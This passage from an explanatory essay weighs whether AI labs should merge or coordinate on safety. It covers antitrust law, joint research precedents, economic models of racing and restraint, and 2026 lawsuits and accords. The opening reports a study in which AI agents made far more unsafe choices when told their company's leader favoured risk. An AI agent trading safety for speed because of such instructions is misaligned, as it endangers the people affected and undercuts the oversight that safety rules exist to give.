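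Instructions had a much larger effect than the number of players. When the researchers told models that their company's leader was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If labs let AI agents make more of their research decisions, a developer's instructions to those agents could affect safety more than the number of its rivals.

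## Could labs gain the benefits of merging while staying separate?

Several smaller steps would bring some of a merger's benefits while the labs still competed for customers. Labs could pay for a joint safety laboratory, publish their capability findings, or all accept the same binding limit on the speed of capability research. A government could also put pretraining in a single project and let companies compete to turn its models into products.

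| Step | What it keeps from a merger | What it gives up | What it needs from US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety laboratory | Shared costs and findings in safety research | Any control over the race | Nothing new |
| Open publication of capability findings | No lab can get far ahead | Secrecy from foreign rivals, and some of the reward for a discovery | Nothing new, if each lab decides alone |
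| Common rule on speed | More time for safety research | Pooled compute | Probably a new law or a waiver |
| Single pretraining project | Pooled compute, and no domestic race in pretraining | Independent attempts at pretraining | A new law |

### How US law treats a merger

The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must report large deals to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before completing them. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises an industry's Herfindahl index by more than 1 percentage point, to above 18 percent. Merging the three leading labs would raise the index from 22 to 58 percent if market share is measured by compute. A court would probably look at sales instead, but the result would have to be very different for the merger to avoid the presumption.

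The agencies also ask whether a merger would reduce innovation, because the merged company might drop one of two competing projects or have less reason to start new ones. In 2001 the drug company Genzyme bought Novazyme, its only close rival in developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal muscle disorder. The FTC investigated and took no action. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said in 2004 that he had found no sign that the merger had slowed research, and that it had let scientists compare the two companies' enzymes directly. Another commissioner, Mozelle Thompson, dissented because the deal had ended competition between them. Regulators approved Genzyme's treatment in 2006, but nobody can know whether two rivals would have finished sooner.

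Merging companies can defend a deal by pointing to its benefits, but antitrust agencies count only those the companies couldn't get without merging. If the companies could save the same money on safety research through a joint laboratory, those savings wouldn't help justify a merger.

### A joint safety laboratory

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm, but the act makes courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms. If the members notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues over the venture can recover only their actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount.

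The act's protection doesn't cover agreements to restrict members' research outside the venture, except where the venture needs to protect confidential information. Labs could therefore use the act to run a joint safety laboratory, but not to limit each other's capability research.

Such a laboratory could provide much of a merger's safety benefit. In the earlier example of two labs with large spillovers, cooperating only on research produced about two thirds of the increase in research that a full merger did. Customers also bought more than they would have from a merged firm, because the labs still competed on price.

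Fourteen chip makers, including Intel and IBM, founded Sematech, the best-known American research consortium, in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department paid about half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year until 1996. Members were reluctant to show each other their best manufacturing processes, so Sematech turned to helping suppliers build better equipment that every member could buy. AI labs might likewise share tests and monitoring tools more readily than details of how they train their models.

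American chip makers regained the world lead in the early 1990s, but Intel's success in microprocessors and a trade agreement with Japan also contributed. In 1996, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chip makers and estimated that Sematech had reduced its members' total research spending by about 9 percent. They thought the members were avoiding duplicated work. That is a good result if the aim is to save money, but a joint safety laboratory could disappoint its supporters if the labs cut their own safety research and spent the savings on capability research.

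### The smog case

Cooperation can also suppress safety work. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over joint research on pollution-control devices. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on the devices without royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing or advertising the devices, and to install them only on dates they all accepted.

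California's experience supports the accusation. The carmakers told the state that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from independent manufacturers. That approval triggered a state law requiring controls on 1966 models, and the carmakers then announced that they could have their own systems ready for 1966. They settled the case in 1969 without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had conspired.

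The carmakers had little reason to want the research to succeed, because pollution controls cost them money and mostly benefited people other than the buyer. Because they shared every patent, no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device first. AI labs have more reason to prevent accidents that would hurt their own business, but their position on harms to the public is similar to the carmakers'. A joint laboratory would be less vulnerable to this problem if each lab promised a minimum level of spending and remained free to do more. Independent researchers could show which precautions are already possible, as California's outside manufacturers did for pollution controls.

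### Slowing down alone

A lab could also slow down by itself and hope that others follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares this with a common rule for all labs. In its main case, a rule that almost stopped capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If only one lab cut its research that far, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance would fall to 57 percent. One lab slowing down alone would therefore achieve 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk.

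Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own research becoming safer. If the other two labs did not respond, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61 percent, so their response lowers it by only another four points. The restrained lab would also finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 in 80 chance of winning the commercial prize.

The 27 percent figure depends on Gan's assumption that each lab causes a third of the danger. If the danger depended only on the most reckless lab, as in Polborn's model, one lab's restraint would help only by slowing the others. But the others might not slow down. With three labs, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab gets anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as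 much. A large amount of restraint still makes the rivals slow down, but a modest amount might achieve almost nothing beyond the lab's own reduction in risk.

A shared rule avoids this problem but needs enforcement, because any lab could gain by secretly exceeding the slow pace it requires. Someone would have to measure how much compute each lab uses for capability research, and foreign labs would have to accept a similar limit or be too far behind to take advantage.

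### Publishing every discovery

In the same model, if each lab published all of its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even with no limit on research. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. Each lab's discoveries would also move every other lab closer to dangerous capabilities. A lab deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh all of the added danger against the benefit of everyone finishing sooner, which is the same comparison that would determine a common rule.

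In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that published after three months would keep a three-month head start, which in Gan's main case raises its odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Labs could also keep their best work private. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign labs could read whatever the American labs published. Chinese labs already catch up within months without that help.

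The model also assumes that combining the labs' findings doesn't make research faster. If three labs kept half their compute in capability research and never duplicated each other's work, full sharing would instead speed them up as much as pooling their compute. Publication slows the race only if the labs do much less research because they lose their competitive advantage. They might, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can use immediately. But they would then also do less research into useful improvements that add little danger.

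### Could rivals slow down without an agreement?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government help. Each firm can change its speed at any time, whereas in their earlier race model a firm that stopped could never start again. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay within what that knowledge can handle, but once either goes beyond it, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

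Suppose racing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, while safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. If the danger of going beyond the safe level is below 5 percent a year, the extra 5 percent is worth having, so both firms race.

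If the danger is above 5 percent a year, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but they might race anyway. A leader whose rival will race whatever it does gives up 15 percentage points of yearly profit growth by slowing to half speed, so it will slow down only if the danger is above 15 percent a year. Between 5 and 15 percent, the firms could end up either racing or keeping pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

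In this example, a merged owner that advanced both firms' products together would slow down whenever the danger was above 5 percent. Merging would therefore make no difference below 5 percent, or above 15 percent, where the firms could restrain themselves without it. Between 5 and 15 percent, merging would guarantee restraint that separate firms might or might not achieve.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a new model, one firm could race in secret and build a lead before the other responded. The table shows how long the delay between developing and releasing a model can be while still letting both firms keep pace with safety, assuming they discount future profits by 15 percent a year.

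| Danger per year beyond the safe level | What the firms do if they see each other's progress at once | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | None |
| 5.5% | Either | 6 months |
| 6% | Either | 12 months |
| 10% | Either | 5.8 years |
| Above 15% | Keep pace with safety | Any |

With any delay, a race is also possible at every level of danger, although that result uses a weaker test of what firms would do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the delay, but rivals would have to learn what the evaluators found. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors let it remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication, so a rival might not find out in time.

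Faster safety research would help in this model. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the two dividing lines would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, because the firms would give up less growth to keep pace with safety. But in Gan's model, more productive safety research makes labs race faster, because an extra month then removes less danger. Which model is more realistic depends on whether labs could recognise a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh assume that such a pace exists and that both firms know it, which is generous for current AI.

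In the model, both firms can restrain themselves without a deal by watching each other. American law generally allows competitors to respond to each other's behaviour as long as they decide separately. But public offers to slow down if others do the same can look like the start of an agreement.

### The dispute over a waiver

That question reached the courts in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and said some of this would need government support. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already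 been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes this as a potential harm to paying subscribers. The complaint contains no internal documents. According to Stan, the consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' public replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

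The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, and supporting the same idea in public may not count as one. If they prove it, good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

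Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow development. The lawyer Evan Miller argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Lehane doesn't expect to need a waiver, because airlines already share safety information and the Obama administration allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. Neither precedent involved competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law.

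The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted protection from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

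Critics outside the government agreed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. It points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it.

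The models partly support this objection. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, so a common rule could protect whichever lab was in front when the rule took effect. But the rule could apply only to the most advanced labs and leave smaller ones free to catch up. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits only of the top labs. That seems unlikely to keep out a company like Cohere, though a rule that every newcomer had to satisfy might.

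### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The administration announced an executive order the same day. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

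The Accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its message as pressing ahead with optimism while the companies police themselves. In Gan's model, the race would therefore stay as fast as before, although audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, using compute that had served their customers. The same safety share under a common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

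The regular meetings could spread good practices, but as with the carmakers' arrangement, companies that write standards together may settle on what the least willing member will accept. The Accord doesn't require them to publish their audits, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a stricter standard was possible.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the labs, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies obeying such a law would be much safer from antitrust claims than companies following a private agreement. They can also campaign for it together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors from jointly asking for a law. The government would then decide the pace, which answers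 part of Karpf's objection, although the labs would still have a lot of influence over the law's contents.

### One project for pretraining

A law could also merge only one part of the labs' work. A single project would pretrain the most capable models and test them for catastrophic risks. Five or more companies would then adapt those models, build products with them and sell access. The law would bar the project from selling anything to the public, so it couldn't charge consumers monopoly prices or favour its own products.

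This would end the domestic race to pretrain larger models while keeping competition on price and service. It would also concentrate less power than a full merger, if someone could stop the project's staff from using its strongest models for their own purposes. But it would lose the benefit of several teams trying different approaches to pretraining, and a project that couldn't profit from a better model might have little reason to build one.

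The race might also shift to the training that follows pretraining. If models now improve mainly through this later training, as Goldstein and Salib argue, companies free to do as much of it as they liked could keep racing by further training the project's models. If the project did the later training for them, they would have much less to compete on. The law would have to define where pretraining ends, and Congress or a regulator would have to revise that definition as training methods changed.
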